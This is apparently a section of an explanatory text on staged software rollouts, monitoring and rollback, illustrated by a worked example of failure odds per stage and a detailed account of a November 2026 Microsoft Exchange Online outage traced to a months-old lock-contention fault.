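The trial shows no failures nine times out of ten. If the service handles a billion requests a day, the same fault causes about 100 failures a day after full release. The table assumes that each stage lasts one day.

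| Share of requests | Requests in the stage | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 100 million | 10 | more than 99.99% |
| 100% | 1 billion | 100 | practically certain |

By the rule of three, a trial needs about 30 million requests to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering this fault. That would take three days at 1 per cent of traffic, or a month at 0.1 per cent. A stage should therefore last until the new version has handled enough requests, not for a fixed number of days.

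### Monitoring and rollback

A failure during a trial is useful only if somebody notices it. Suppose one request in 100,000 already fails for ordinary reasons, such as a lost connection. At a billion requests a day, that is about 10,000 failures, normally varying by around 100 from day to day. The 100 extra failures from the new fault wouldn't stand out even after full release. To notice them, the team has to sort failures by kind or add a specific check. For `split`, an alarm for negative parts of a payment would go off the first time one appeared.

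Rollback means returning to the previous version, either by reinstalling the old code or by using a feature flag, a switch that turns the new code off without a reinstall. It works best when the change is recent, because the team can suspect it straight away and the old version is still ready to use. In October 2025, Microsoft suspected that a configuration change had caused an outage of Azure, its cloud computing service. Gupta's *Microsoft Azure, 365 Services hit by significant global outage* reports that Microsoft blocked further changes and returned to its last known good state. The services were recovering strongly about five hours after the first user reports.

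The release system can also have faults. In September 2020, a dormant fault in the release system for Microsoft's sign-in service caused an update to go to all the rings at once. ZDNet reports that engineers knew of the problem within five minutes, but the automatic rollback failed because the release system's data was corrupted, and they had to restore the settings by hand. Microsoft later expanded its rollback drills and ran them more often.

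### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, a fault that had been dormant for more than three months made Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, unavailable to most users for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a Windows defect in gateway servers, which handle connections between users and the service. The defect affected only a configuration that Exchange Online used, not ordinary Windows installations.

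Microsoft had introduced the fault in July, in a fix for an earlier problem. Its preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, confirms that the change went through "safe deployment" over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without any effect. Under certain loads, though, the new code caused lock contention, in which many tasks wait for the same resource and work piles up. The contention was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said in a statement, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), that the company's load tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores.

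The fault became active when three conditions coincided. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging service, had moved to the gateway that served Exchange Online. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination within normal operating limits. It attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before in its preliminary report, but to planned maintenance in its final report.

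If traffic is spread evenly, losing 14 per cent of the servers increases the load on each of the others by about 16 per cent. When servers began to fail, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then failed too. According to the preliminary report, more than 80 per cent of the gateway's servers had stopped responding in less than two hours. Each working server would then have had to carry about five times its usual load. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives the same 80 per cent figure from the final report but applies it only to North America. A separate problem stopped the barriers between groups of servers from containing the failure, as they were meant to.

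The table combines times from El Cronista, Information Age and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway that serves Exchange Online. |
| 16:20 | The worldwide disruption begins. |
| 19:20 | Engineers establish that the overload comes from missing servers, not from more traffic. |
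| 13 November, 00:30 | They find that competing processes are blocking connections. |
| 07:20 | They reverse the July change on part of the capacity. |
| 16:10 | The active disruption ends. |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved. |

Lamanna wrote that the usual tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly reverse one from several months earlier, as iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports. Engineers had to write an update that restored the old behaviour. According to El Cronista, they then had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use. Servers that came back too early failed again under the waiting traffic.

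The three clean months were weaker evidence than they looked. Suppose a thousand servers ran the new code for 2,200 hours each. If they failed independently, 2.2 million clean hours would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 730,000 server-hours, and losing most of the servers within two hours would be practically impossible. But the servers shared the same code and much of the same load, so it is more realistic to count the period as a single trial of 2,200 hours. The rule of three then rules out only failures that happen more often than about once a month.

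A longer staged release would probably not have helped unless the three conditions had coincided during it. Engineers might have found the fault by load-testing the newest machines, or by running a controlled trial in which they sent extra traffic to a few live servers until they slowed down. Neither method requires anyone to predict lock contention, but someone has to choose a load well above what the servers normally carry.

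According to El Cronista, Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause of the outage, so it isn't evidence about machine-written code. But a model could have introduced the same fault, and the same tests would have missed it.

Microsoft's planned remedies mostly aim to contain failures. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft conferma* reports that Microsoft will limit Teams failovers to the affected regions by the end of 2026, and will separate different services' gateway resources and improve testing by March 2027. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, which relays a Reuters report on internal memos, adds that Microsoft is working on load shedding, in which an overloaded system refuses some requests so it can keep serving others.

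The memos also set a goal of detecting urgent security problems and safely deploying the fixes worldwide within an hour. An earlier fix had taken five to six days. Faster repairs shorten users' exposure to a known fault, but they leave less time to find new faults in the repair. The July change was a fix, and several weeks of gradual release had not revealed its fault.

### Where staged release does not help

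Staged release limits how many people a failure affects, but not how badly it affects each of them. Rollback restores the old code without undoing what the new code did. If `split` has sent someone the wrong payment, the company has to ask for the money back, and if a program has published private data, nobody can make it private again. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations in the Microsoft outage. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) states that no email was lost, but according to Punto Informatico, some delayed messages to consumer accounts inactive for more than 30 days expired undelivered. If a single failure would be unacceptable, even the first stage is too large, and the team needs a trial in which the code can't do harm.

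A team can run the new version alongside the old one on real requests and use only the old version's answers. Comparing the two sets of answers is the best way to catch wrong results that look normal, which monitoring for crashes and delays can't detect. If `split` misreads percentages as relative weights, every payout is wrong but looks normal. If the new version serves 1 per cent of traffic, few recipients may notice, and the team may take the lack of complaints as a reason to continue the release. A comparison with the old version would show the difference on the first payout. If a feature has no old version, somebody has to check a sample of the results against what the requester wanted.

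A trial can miss faults with rare triggers because it covers only the conditions that occur while it lasts. Running more requests helps if each has the same small chance of failing, as in the table of stages, but not if the fault appears only on 29 February or after 248 days of continuous running. A team can test such conditions directly, but only if it has thought of them.

Staging also gives little protection once every server runs the new version, because a condition that affects all of them can then stop the whole service. Keeping some servers on an older or different version can help, if they have enough capacity to take over. Microsoft had two separately designed gateway systems, and iTnews reports that Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps recovered earlier than Exchange Online because they could move off the faulty one and it couldn't. But moving Teams traffic between those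 gateways had helped to trigger the outage.
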